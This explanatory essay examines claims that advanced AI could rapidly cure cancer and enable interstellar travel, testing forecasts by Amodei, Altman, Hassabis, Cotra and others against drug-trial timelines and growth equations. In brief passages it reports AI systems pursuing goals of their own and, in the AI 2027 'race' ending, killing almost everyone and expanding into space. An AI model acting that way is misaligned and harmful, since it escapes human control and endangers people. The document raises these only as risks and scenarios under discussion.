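# Could advanced AI quickly cure cancer and take us to the stars? The optimistic case, its critics and the risks

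## What is being promised

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) say it will make scientific discoveries far sooner than human researchers could, and they give this as a main reason for building it. Their usual example is cancer. Some futurists also expect advanced AI to work out how to send spacecraft to other stars. Many of the same people warn that the technology could do enormous harm, and even cause human extinction. How much danger would be justified depends partly on how large the benefits are and how soon they could come.

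### The promise and where it came from

In September 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post called "Abundant Intelligence", "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer," a passage quoted by The Independent. Compute is processing power, measured here by the electricity it uses, and ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Altman added that the same amount might instead give every student on earth a personal tutor, and that nobody would want to choose between the two. He also used the post to argue for building data centres. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key" to OpenAI's revenue growth* linked the post to a planned $100 billion investment by the chip maker Nvidia. By August 2026 the world's AI data centres had reached an estimated 30 gigawatts, according to the news site Transformer.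 They had not produced a cure for cancer, but that power was spread across many companies and purposes, and Altman had said only "maybe".

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival company and the maker of the AI model Claude. In August 2026 he wrote on X that talk of AI curing cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people found it deceptive. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that he saw "early glimmers" of results in biology and vowed to make no empty promises in the meantime.

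Amodei named a date despite this vow. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, which was about to list on the stock market, began marketing its shares with a video in which he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in "less than a decade". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called that impossible. Anthropic's seven founders were more guarded in their letter to investors, writing of "potentially curing" these diseases and of bringing cures "within reach". A pitch to investors is weak evidence for a medical forecast, and TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quoted a biotech executive who said it smelled of desperation. Amodei also has a personal reason for wanting speed. At the company's stock market debut he said that his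 father had died of a disease that became curable two years later, according to Mint's *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives*.

The idea is much older than these companies. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human ability would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His argument joins cancer drugs and starships in one promise, because on his reasoning every later invention follows from the same machine. The promise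 has come with his condition about control ever since. When the physicist Stephen Hawking opened a research centre in Cambridge in 2016, he said powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity". In the same speech he spoke of an end to disease and poverty.

### Which AI is meant

People who make the promise do not all mean the same kind of AI. *Narrow AI* is built for one kind of problem. The best-known scientific example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. It is extremely good at this and can do very little else.

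*Powerful AI* is Amodei's own term. He first defined it in 2024 and repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and it can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its makers can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he thought it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. He also cautioned that the response time of the physical world may hold the system back, a limit that matters a great deal for medicine.

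*Superintelligence*, a word the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized with his 2014 book of that name, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. This overlaps with Amodei's definition but is not the same. A million copies of a first-rate biologist would meet much of Amodei's definition even if no single copy could think of anything beyond the ability of the best human scientists.

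The difference shows up in what AI leaders mean when they mention cancer. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) compares three of them. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, means tools like AlphaFold that speed up the search for drugs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, passed on the story of a man who used ChatGPT to find the people and techniques to make a personalised vaccine for his dog's tumour. Amodei's is the only one of the three that needs Good's machine, because he relies on recursive self-improvement, in which a model trains a better model until one is capable enough to solve nearly everything.

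### Cancer, and what would count as a cure

Cancer is more than 200 diseases, as Transformer points out, which start in different types of cell and different parts of the body. Sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis are each caused by a single faulty molecule, but most cancers are not, so one drug for all of them is very unlikely.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, estimated that there were about 20 million new cancer cases and 9.7 million cancer deaths worldwide in 2022, or more than 180,000 deaths a week. It expects more than 35 million new cases a year by 2050, mainly because the world's population is growing and ageing. Survival has improved a good deal in rich countries. In the United States, the American Cancer Society puts five-year survival for all cancers combined, relative to people without cancer, at about 70%, up from about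 half in the mid-1970s. The rate varies widely by type of cancer, and is about 13% for pancreatic cancer but well over 90% for thyroid cancer.

Against these figures, "curing cancer" can mean at least four things.

The most modest promise is a cure for *one type of cancer*. Doctors already cure most men with testicular cancer and most children with the most common childhood leukaemia. If AI added another type, patients would benefit greatly, but this would fall far short of what the investors' video described.

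A more demanding meaning is that *most patients survive long term*. Epidemiologists speak of a statistical cure when, some years after diagnosis, a group of patients dies no faster than the general population. Demsas argues that AI that found more tumours early would take medicine a good part of the way towards long-term survival for most patients. She gives a five-year survival rate of nearly 100% for breast cancer that has not spread and 31 to 33% for breast cancer that has reached distant organs. The argument has force, but screening can raise survival rates without lengthening lives. Suppose a woman will die of a tumour at 70 whatever her doctors do. If they find it at 68, she survives two years after diagnosis. If a better scan finds it at 64, she survives six and counts as a five-year survivor, even though she still dies at 70.

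A third meaning, which avoids that problem by counting deaths, is that *deaths fall by 95%*. Amodei considered a reduction on this scale possible in his 2024 forecast for biology. A 95% cut from the 2022 figure would leave just under half a million deaths a year. The American Cancer Society estimates that the US death rate from cancer fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022, or around 1.3% a year. At that pace, a 95% fall would take more than two centuries. To achieve it in ten years, the rate would have to fall by about 26% every year.

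The last version of the promise is *no cancer at all*, which is how most listeners will have understood "relics of the past". Better treatment alone could not achieve this, because the 20 million new cases would still occur. Cancers arise from genetic damage that builds up in dividing cells over a lifetime, so eliminating cancer would require preventing that damage, or catching its results, in practically everyone.

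### From the laboratory to the patient

Drug development begins with a target, usually a protein that researchers believe drives the disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it. Daphne Koller, founder of the drug company Insitro, likens this search to cutting a key for a lock. They then test the molecule on cells and later on animals to see whether it has a useful effect and at what dose it becomes poisonous.

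Trials in people follow, normally in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people to find a safe dose. In cancer trials these are mostly patients, because many cancer drugs are too toxic for healthy volunteers. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take the drug, and researchers look for early signs that it works. In phase 3, researchers compare the drug with the best existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. They assign patients to one or the other at random, so that a difference in results is likely to come from the drug. The company then submits its data to a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

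*Must AI cure cancer?*, in Faster, Please!, cites a Goldman Sachs report that a new drug typically costs more than $2 billion and takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and that fewer than 10% of the candidates that enter preclinical testing (the stage before human trials) win approval. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* gives 10 to 12 years and notes that testing and review take up most of that time, not the search for a molecule.

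Much of the waiting comes from what the trials have to measure. An *endpoint* is the outcome by which researchers judge a drug. In cancer the most convincing one is overall survival, or how long patients live. Others include the time until the tumour grows again and the share of patients still in complete remission after five years. Measuring that share takes at least five years, however well the drug was designed. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Transformer cites, points out that better odds of a drug working do not speed up the proof that it works. Researchers can sometimes replace survival with a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier sign such as a shrinking tumour or a change in a blood test, but they then need evidence, also from patients, that the sign predicts longer life.

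### What reaching the stars could mean

"Going to the stars" can mean at least as wide a range of things as "curing cancer". The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light years away, about 40 trillion kilometres. Speeds for such journeys are usually given as fractions of *c*, the speed of light.

| Goal | Time to the nearest star | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| A probe like Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977 | About 75,000 years, if it were heading there | Existing technology |
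| A gram-scale probe at 0.2c | About 21 years, and 4 more for its signal to come back | A very thin sail, and a giant laser to push it |
| A crewed ship at 0.1c | About 42 years, plus time to speed up and slow down | Life support for decades, and a way to brake |
| Self-replicating probes | As long as the speed allows, then more time to build copies | Machines that can mine, refine and manufacture with no help from home |

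In one sense, humanity has already sent a craft on an interstellar journey, because Voyager 1 has left the region of space dominated by the Sun's particle wind. The gram-scale probe has been a serious proposal since 2016, when the investor Yuri Milner, alongside Hawking, announced Breakthrough Starshot. Such a probe would fly past its target in hours, unable to stop. A crewed ship is a far larger undertaking because it would have to carry much more mass and stop at its destination. Self-replicating probes would land on an asteroid or a planet, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on, so a single launch could in principle lead to the exploration of the whole galaxy. A forecast that AI will "take us to the stars" is too vague to assess unless its author specifies which of these missions it means.

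### Three claims inside one promise

The promise bundles together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One promise is that *AI makes the discovery*, meaning that it finds the drug or a workable design for the ship. Altman's sentence covers only this, since an AI could "figure out how to cure cancer" without having treated anyone. Hassabis's suggestion, reported by NDTV, that AI could shorten a decade of drug discovery to weeks also covers the search but not the trials.

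Another promise is that *the discovery reaches people, or gets built, quickly*. Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, so he has no obvious motive to talk AI down. He told the Financial Times that within a decade AI could cut the average development time from 12 years to about eight, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. Amodei's decade ends in November 2036. An average drug that takes eight years would have to start development by late 2028 to arrive in time, and one that takes 12 years would have had to start in 2024. Some drugs beat the average, and regulators grant accelerated approval to cancer treatments more often than to others, so a few spectacular cures by 2036 are still possible. But these timelines count heavily against the end of four whole groups of disease, as promised in the investors'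 video. Starships also face a delay between design and construction. Starshot has had an outline design for a decade, and nobody has built the laser.

The remaining claim is that *the gain is worth the danger*. Amodei lists what could go wrong with a country of geniuses in a datacenter: it could pursue goals of its own, help terrorists kill on a large scale, give a dictator control of the world, put masses of people out of work, or change society too fast for it to cope. He thinks the odds of coming through are good if people act carefully. Someone could accept his medical forecast and still think the danger too great, or doubt that cures will come within a decade and still think them worth some risk. People also disagree about what the public should give up in return. In August 2026 Altman mocked people in his industry who he thought were offering the public a cure for all disease in exchange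 for its say over the future, and called this "a terrible sales pitch". The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* treated the remark as a reversal of his post from the year before. The two statements are compatible, because the post was about whether AI could find a cure and the remark was about who would hold power afterwards.

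## The case for a century of medical progress in ten years

Much of the current debate about rapid cures goes back to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Dario Amodei published in October 2024. He predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives, which he then thought could happen as early as 2026. Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience before he turned to AI, but he described his forecasts as guesses and expected to get plenty of details wrong.

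### The virtual biologist

Amodei's forecast depends on AI acting as a "virtual biologist" that decides which experiments to run, carries them out through laboratory robots or by instructing people, and invents new ways of measuring things. It would work like the head of a laboratory who directs a group of graduate students. Such an AI could speed up every step of research where thinking causes the delay, rather than data analysis alone. Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for them because, they say, software can analyse their data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they have the wrong kind of AI in mind, and says this is the point people most often misunderstand.

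A virtual biologist would still need someone or something to do the physical work of experiments. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty recounts an example from Sam Rodriques, who ran a laboratory at the Crick Institute in London. His team took six months to discover that one project kept failing because a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and disturbing an enzyme. Rodriques wrote that a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily residue that should not be there to catch the problem. He therefore expects people to remain closely involved in laboratory work for some time.

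Amodei's argument allows for people doing the lab work, so the story does not refute it. But the number of experiments would then depend on laboratories and staff as well as on the number of copies of the AI. The United States has a little over 500,000 life scientists, by McCarty's count, and millions of virtual biologists would have to share them until robots improved. Anthropic seems to have accepted that it needs laboratories. Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, reports that the company has bought several biotech start-ups, has announced its own drug discovery efforts and, according to an unnamed source, has opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area.

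### Why discoveries might come ten times faster

Amodei thinks biologists make perhaps one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, which reads DNA, and CRISPR, which edits it. In CAR-T therapy, doctors take immune cells out of a patient, reprogram them to attack the cancer and put them back. He considers such tools so valuable because a single one can serve thousands of research projects.

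He claims that these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if the world had many more talented researchers, and that powerful AI would in effect supply them.

He observes that a tiny number of scientists make these discoveries, and that the same people often make several. That suggests skill, since luck or long blind searches would spread success more widely. In *From Machines of Loving Grace*, a page of notes on the essay, Lockwood calls this "a powerfully compelling argument". But the pattern could also arise because scientists who succeed once attract money, equipment and gifted students, which make a second success more likely.

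Amodei also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. He writes that scientists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, a defence that bacteria use against viruses, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The history fits his argument less well than this suggests. In 1987 biologists had noticed only some odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. In 2005 researchers reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could discover only with far larger collections of genetic sequences than existed in 1987. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria, and in 2012 researchers showed that they could make it cut DNA wherever they chose. A cleverer scientist might have saved some of those 25 years, but much of the time went on gathering data and doing experiments.

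Another of his reasons is that successful projects were often small and cheap, or began as afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money. That conclusion is hard to judge without knowing how many small, cheap projects failed.

Finally, he thinks that most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so extra researchers could work on many of them at once instead of waiting for earlier results. Amodei believes that hundreds of discoveries could be made by connecting facts that biologists already know. He points to AlphaFold, which outperformed decades of careful physics modelling, as a proof of principle, though he concedes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow field.

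If discoveries came ten times as fast, 5 to 10 years would bring the next 50 to 100 years' worth. But overall progress would speed up tenfold only if everything else sped up as much. Suppose major discoveries supply half of all progress and come ten times as fast, while everything else continues at its old pace. Total progress then runs at 5.5 times the old rate (half of 10 plus half of 1), and 5 to 10 years bring about 27 to 55 years of progress. Amodei gets the full tenfold increase by assuming that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries. He offers no measurement to support this assumption or his estimate that major discoveries account for more than half of progress.

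### Five limits on intelligence

Amodei rejects the idea that a sufficiently clever AI would solve everything within days, and he uses an idea from economics to explain why. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good if it has run out of planes. Similarly, extra intelligence helps with some tasks much more than with others. He calls the amount it helps the *marginal returns to intelligence*, and he lists five things that can limit those returns.

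- *The speed of the outside world.* Experiments take time however well someone has planned them. Human cells divide only about once a day, and McCarty notes that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week.
- *Data.* Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that they would do much better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by building a bigger particle accelerator sooner.
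- *Intrinsic complexity.* In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten days.
- *Constraints from humans.* Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people all slow things down. Amodei names nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but had far less effect than they could have had, because of regulation or misplaced fear.
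- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

In biology, Amodei expects the first three to matter most, with human constraints becoming important once clinical trials begin. He considers only the laws of physics absolute and expects most of the limits to loosen with time. AI might, for example, develop laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals, or build the instruments that collect missing data. McCarty gives a small example. Biologists often grow DNA inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, but a bacterium from a salt marsh in the state of Georgia doubles every 9.4 minutes. Switching to a faster organism could cut a day or two from many experiments.

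These limits explain why Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, even though both would require at least 100 times the normal rate. He argues that some experiments take a fixed time and that scientists must repeat them a certain number of times, because they cannot deduce the results by logic. A single year is too short for those rounds, however many laboratories take part. Ten years may be long enough, and many projects can then run their rounds in parallel.

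### Latency and throughput

AI could enormously increase the number of projects finished per year, which engineers call *throughput*, while doing much less to shorten the time each project takes from start to finish, or *latency*.

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, seven of them in clinical trials. If AI does all the other work ten times faster, the remaining five years shrink to six months and the drug takes 7.5 years. If AI does that work instantly, the drug still takes seven years, which is only 1.7 times as fast as before. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

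speed-up = total time ÷ (fixed time + remaining time ÷ *s*)

Here *s* is how many times faster AI does the part it can accelerate. However large *s* becomes, the overall speed-up never exceeds the total time divided by the fixed time, in this case 12 ÷ 7.

The number of drugs that can be developed at once has no such ceiling. If companies run 100 drug programmes at a time and one in ten succeeds, they get ten new drugs from each batch. If AI let them run 1,000 at once with the same success rate, they would get 100, though each drug would still take seven years. They would also need about ten times as many trial patients and doctors, which extra intelligence does not directly supply.

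When a trial fails, researchers learn from it and try again with a better drug. If each attempt takes seven years, only one fits into Amodei's decade. His forecast of a compressed century therefore works only if the first attempt usually succeeds or if trials become much shorter. He expects some of both, with about a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well and "a few tries" to get there.

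Some results will be slow to confirm however fast trials become. Amodei thinks the compressed century could double the human lifespan to about 150 years, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75. But he concedes in a footnote that if AI achieved this within 5 to 10 years, people might not know it yet.

### The cancer forecast and the 2% trend

Amodei suggests that cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. He argues that because death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades, human scientists are already on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and that AI would get there sooner.

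But the trend does not reach 95%. Each year's fall is 2% of the remaining death rate, so the reductions get smaller over time. After *n* years, the fraction left is 0.98ⁿ. The table also shows the slower decline of about 1.3% a year that the American figures for 1991 to 2022 imply.

| Years of progress | Fall in death rate at 2% a year | Fall in death rate at 1.3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 48% |
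| 100 | 87% | 73% |
| 148 | 95% | 86% |

By Amodei's own figure, 50 to 100 years of normal progress would cut the cancer death rate by 64 to 87%. That would be an extraordinary achievement, and it supports his claim about "most cancer". If the same cut applied to the 9.7 million cancer deaths worldwide in 2022, 1.3 million to 3.5 million would remain. A 95% cut would take about 148 years of progress at the same rate.

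Amodei could close the gap in two ways. He could assume that AI speeds up progress more, by about 15 times to fit 148 years of it into ten, or about 30 times to fit it into five. He does not rule out such speeds, but his main forecast is tenfold. He could also assume that each year's worth of progress achieves more than it used to. The death rate would then have to fall by about 3% per year's worth of progress if AI delivers 100 years' worth, or by nearly 6% if it delivers 50.

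Amodei gives some reasons to expect larger steps. He hopes for very selective drugs that stop cancers early, and for treatments adapted to the genome of each patient's tumour, which currently take too much time and expertise to offer widely. But the steps could also be smaller. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which AI research cannot simply repeat. Researchers also tend to defeat the easier cancers first, and Amodei expects some rare and difficult ones to persist.

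The trend supports his forecast for new cases even less, because the 2% figure is for deaths, and epidemiologists expect the number of new cases to keep rising. Cutting new cases by 95% would require a breakthrough in prevention. That may happen, but the forecast then depends on hopes for particular new technologies, not on the extrapolation that makes it sound cautious.

### Would AI stop at the level of human genius?

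Some readers think Amodei is far too cautious. His forecast for the next 5 to 10 years involves millions of AIs somewhat better than the best human scientists, and it seems to assume that they improve little from there. These readers see no reason why the AIs should stay at that level. More capable AI could design better AI and greatly expand the supply of energy and computing power. It could also directly reduce the bottlenecks in research, for example by building robots that run experiments much faster than people can. Amodei argues that the best discoveries in biology are tools that overcome complexity and missing data, and these readers ask why AI would not invent similar tools for everything else that slows research down.

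He answers in a footnote that AI will probably be used to make more powerful AI, but with less effect than people might imagine, because the returns to intelligence diminish as other limits take over. In the drug example, the drug takes 7.5 years if AI does the non-trial work ten times faster, and still just over seven if AI does it a thousand times faster.

That reply works only if the seven years are fixed, which his critics dispute. Amodei agrees with them that intelligence can eventually find ways around most limits, so they disagree about how soon. The answer probably varies by limit. Faster organisms and better robots could shorten laboratory work considerably. But a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, although AI might help find a surrogate endpoint that doctors could trust.

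Amodei has another, social reason for keeping his forecast moderate. He thinks people can handle only so much change at once, and that his forecast is already close to the limit of what society could absorb without extreme turbulence. He also expects a well-behaved AI to respect laws and avoid disrupting society. His forecast of 5 to 10 years therefore partly reflects how fast he thinks science should go, as well as how fast it could.

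### Hassabis's forecasts

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has made equally bold forecasts, mostly in interviews and with less supporting argument. In April 2025, on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, he spoke of designing drugs in months or even weeks and said that an end to all disease might be within reach in the next decade or so, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* (2025). In his own post about the interview, he was more careful and wrote only that AI might "perhaps one day" solve all disease. At Google's 2026 developer conference, he described the goal as "one day solving all disease" and gave no date, according to Feedbagel's *Google DeepMind CEO claims goal of "solving all disease"* (2026).

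Hassabis makes more specific claims about drug discovery. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a Google spin-off that uses AI to design drugs. He believes that moving the search for drugs from the laboratory into computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient", Fortune (2026) reported in February. At that point Isomorphic's cancer drugs were still in preclinical testing, and the company hoped to begin trials in people by the end of the year. Even with a thousandfold gain in the search, the drug in the 12-year example would take at least seven years to reach patients. Ending all disease within a decade would also require drugs for many conditions that scientists do not yet understand, and much faster trials.

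Hassabis's broader view is close to Amodei's. In June 2026 he told an audience at Stanford that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all mental tasks, could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). If the Industrial Revolution took about a century, the change would take about a decade, the same speedup Amodei predicts for biology. Their agreement is weak evidence, because both run companies trying to build such AI and neither derived the figure from measurements.

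### What Amodei kept and changed in 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in two essays in 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he still thought people would likely get a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade if they dealt with the dangers. But he now listed rapid progress in biology among the risks. People might gain the power to alter human biology or raise human intelligence within a few years, and attempts to make people smarter might also make them unstable or hungry for power.

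He also wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its own successors without human help. This strengthens the objection that AI will not stop at the level of human genius. But he did not change his estimate of the speed of medical progress, which is consistent only if he still believes that factors other than AI's intelligence will limit it.

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives more attention to regulators. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States and Europe. He expects AI to produce more candidates, with larger benefits and fewer safety problems, and thinks some will move faster under existing rules. But he says that without reform, the number of new drugs would "jam or overload" the system. In 2024 he also complained about bureaucracy, but he attributed much of the slowness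 of trials to drugs that barely work. He now says better drugs will not be enough and asks regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some tests, so his forecast depends more openly on decisions governments have yet to make.

The promise to end four groups of disease, made in the investors' video of November 2026, went further than any of these essays. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that in 2024 Amodei had made the timeline conditional on powerful AI arriving and had set a different goal for each disease.

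| Disease | What Amodei forecast in 2024 | What he thought might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases down by 95% or more | Rare and difficult cancers |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention, probably by fairly simple means | Damage in people who already have it |
| Heart disease | Better treatment, after a fall of over 50% in deaths | He promised no cure |
| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions | Conditions that involve the structure of the brain |

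The dates have also become tighter. In June 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI was likely if current trends held for another year or two, until roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028. Adding his 5 to 10 years gives a range from 2032 to 2038, but the video's decade ends in November 2036. To meet that deadline, AI would have to avoid the slow end of his range and also eliminate the diseases he had expected to persist. Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'* reports that Amodei did attach a condition in the video, telling investors that an "age of miracles" was possible "if we do this right". Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, replied that it would be amazing but was not likely. He said most of biology remained unmapped and the slowest part of the work was proving in randomised trials that a drug helps people, Kalinic reports.

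## The case for starships within years of superhuman AI

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* has almost nothing about space travel. He said he wanted to avoid "sci-fi" baggage, because readers take radical forecasts less seriously when they include uploaded minds and space exploration. He did not claim that such technologies were impossible. Less cautious forecasters expect AI to transform every technology, including spacecraft, within a few years of overtaking human researchers.

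### Forecasts that reach into space

The boldest forecast comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to take over invention and develop more powerful successors. A year or two into this process, she writes, they will probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (machines that build things with atomic precision). Such a spacecraft would reach Proxima Centauri in about a fifth of the time that Breakthrough Starshot's proposed probe would take. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) quotes Cotra's forecast to question it.

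Cotra's "year or two" begins only when superhuman AI has taken over research. In October 2025 she told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that AI would probably outdo the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. Perhaps a year or two after that, she said, AIs could be running robots that gather raw materials, make chips and repair the factories. She sees a good chance that the world of 2050 will be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers, a gap she describes as 10,000 years of progress.

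Altman made a looser forecast in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that by 2035 "maybe" people will go from "solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonization the next ...". A first base on Mars would count as beginning to colonise space. His physics example is awkward because Amodei cites particle physics as a field short of data. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise the word "singularity" in 2005. According to Fortune (2026), he expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and people to merge with computers around 2045.

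*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario with two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, developers pause to make their AI safe. In July 2028 the leading American AI makes a deal with its Chinese rival and gets the property rights to most of the resources in space. Fusion power and cures for many diseases follow in 2029. Rockets start launching around 2030, and people settle the solar system and "prepare to go beyond". Even this very fast scenario has no starship in 2030. In the "race" ending, AI kills almost everyone and expands into space.

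Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider their story much more uncertain after 2026. They thought AI might overtake people at all tasks up to five times faster or slower than in the story. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also don't recommend the happier ending. Kokotajlo told interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that it was a "terrifying path", because the developers in it solve the safety problem only at the last minute.

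### More researchers than the world has ever had

None of these forecasts explains in much detail why technology as a whole should speed up so much. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) try to explain it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

They begin with *AI research effort*, which they measure by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. Each year, the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times, and models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run. Together these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

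AI adds little to total research effort at first, but it quickly dominates once it matches the human contribution. If AI and human researchers contribute equally in one year and the trend holds, AI will contribute 25 times as much as people the next year and about 600 times as much the year after that. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably catch up within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. They set out two scenarios for the ten years after that point.

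| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to AI | Training runs stop getting bigger, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement | Training runs keep growing, and better AI makes AI research faster |
| Growth in AI research effort per year | 5 times | 25 times |
| Growth over ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

The aggressive scenario depends on a *software feedback loop*, in which each improvement in AI leads to another at least as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of such a loop at about 50%.

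They call the result a *technology explosion*, and they think it more likely than not that it would deliver a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To convey the pace, they compress the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. On that timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

### How much effort a tenfold speed-up takes

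Ten times as many researchers produce less than ten times as much progress. Some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which is called "fishing out". *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the economy, research effort has grown roughly 20-fold since 1930, while the rate of technological progress has stayed about the same.

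MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation that includes both effects:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ captures duplication, and they set it at 0.75. The exponent β captures how much harder ideas become to find, and they take its value, 2.4, from Bloom and his colleagues. When research effort grows by 4% a year, technology advances by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. "Technology" here means productivity, the amount an economy can produce from given labour and equipment. A century at that rate makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive.

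For AI to make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort must immediately rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, because of duplication. It must then keep rising, because the easy ideas run out ten times sooner. In an ordinary century, 4% annual growth multiplies research effort by about 50, and all of that growth is needed to keep progress steady. A decade at ten times the speed covers a century of progress, so it needs the same 50-fold rise. By the end of that decade, research effort must be about 21.5 × 50, or nearly 1,100, times its starting level.

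*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead gives about 620 times in a footnote, because it converts 4% growth for a century into 40% growth for a decade without fully compounding it. The conclusion holds despite the error, because even the conservative scenario provides ten million times as much effort, which by the paper's calculation would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

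The assumption about laboratories matters far more. In the simple equation, research depends only on thinking, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version that gives a weight of 70% to thinking and 30% to physical labour and equipment. If labour and equipment do not grow at all, thinking has to increase immediately by about 80 times instead of 21.5. To be safe, they raise the total requirement for the decade to 10,000 times, which is still far below ten million.

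This version favours AI because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. In another footnote, based on a suggestion by Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume instead that each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. Ten million times the effort then makes technology advance about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear under this assumption. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how well thinking can replace physical work, and nobody has measured that for researchers who vastly outnumber their laboratories.

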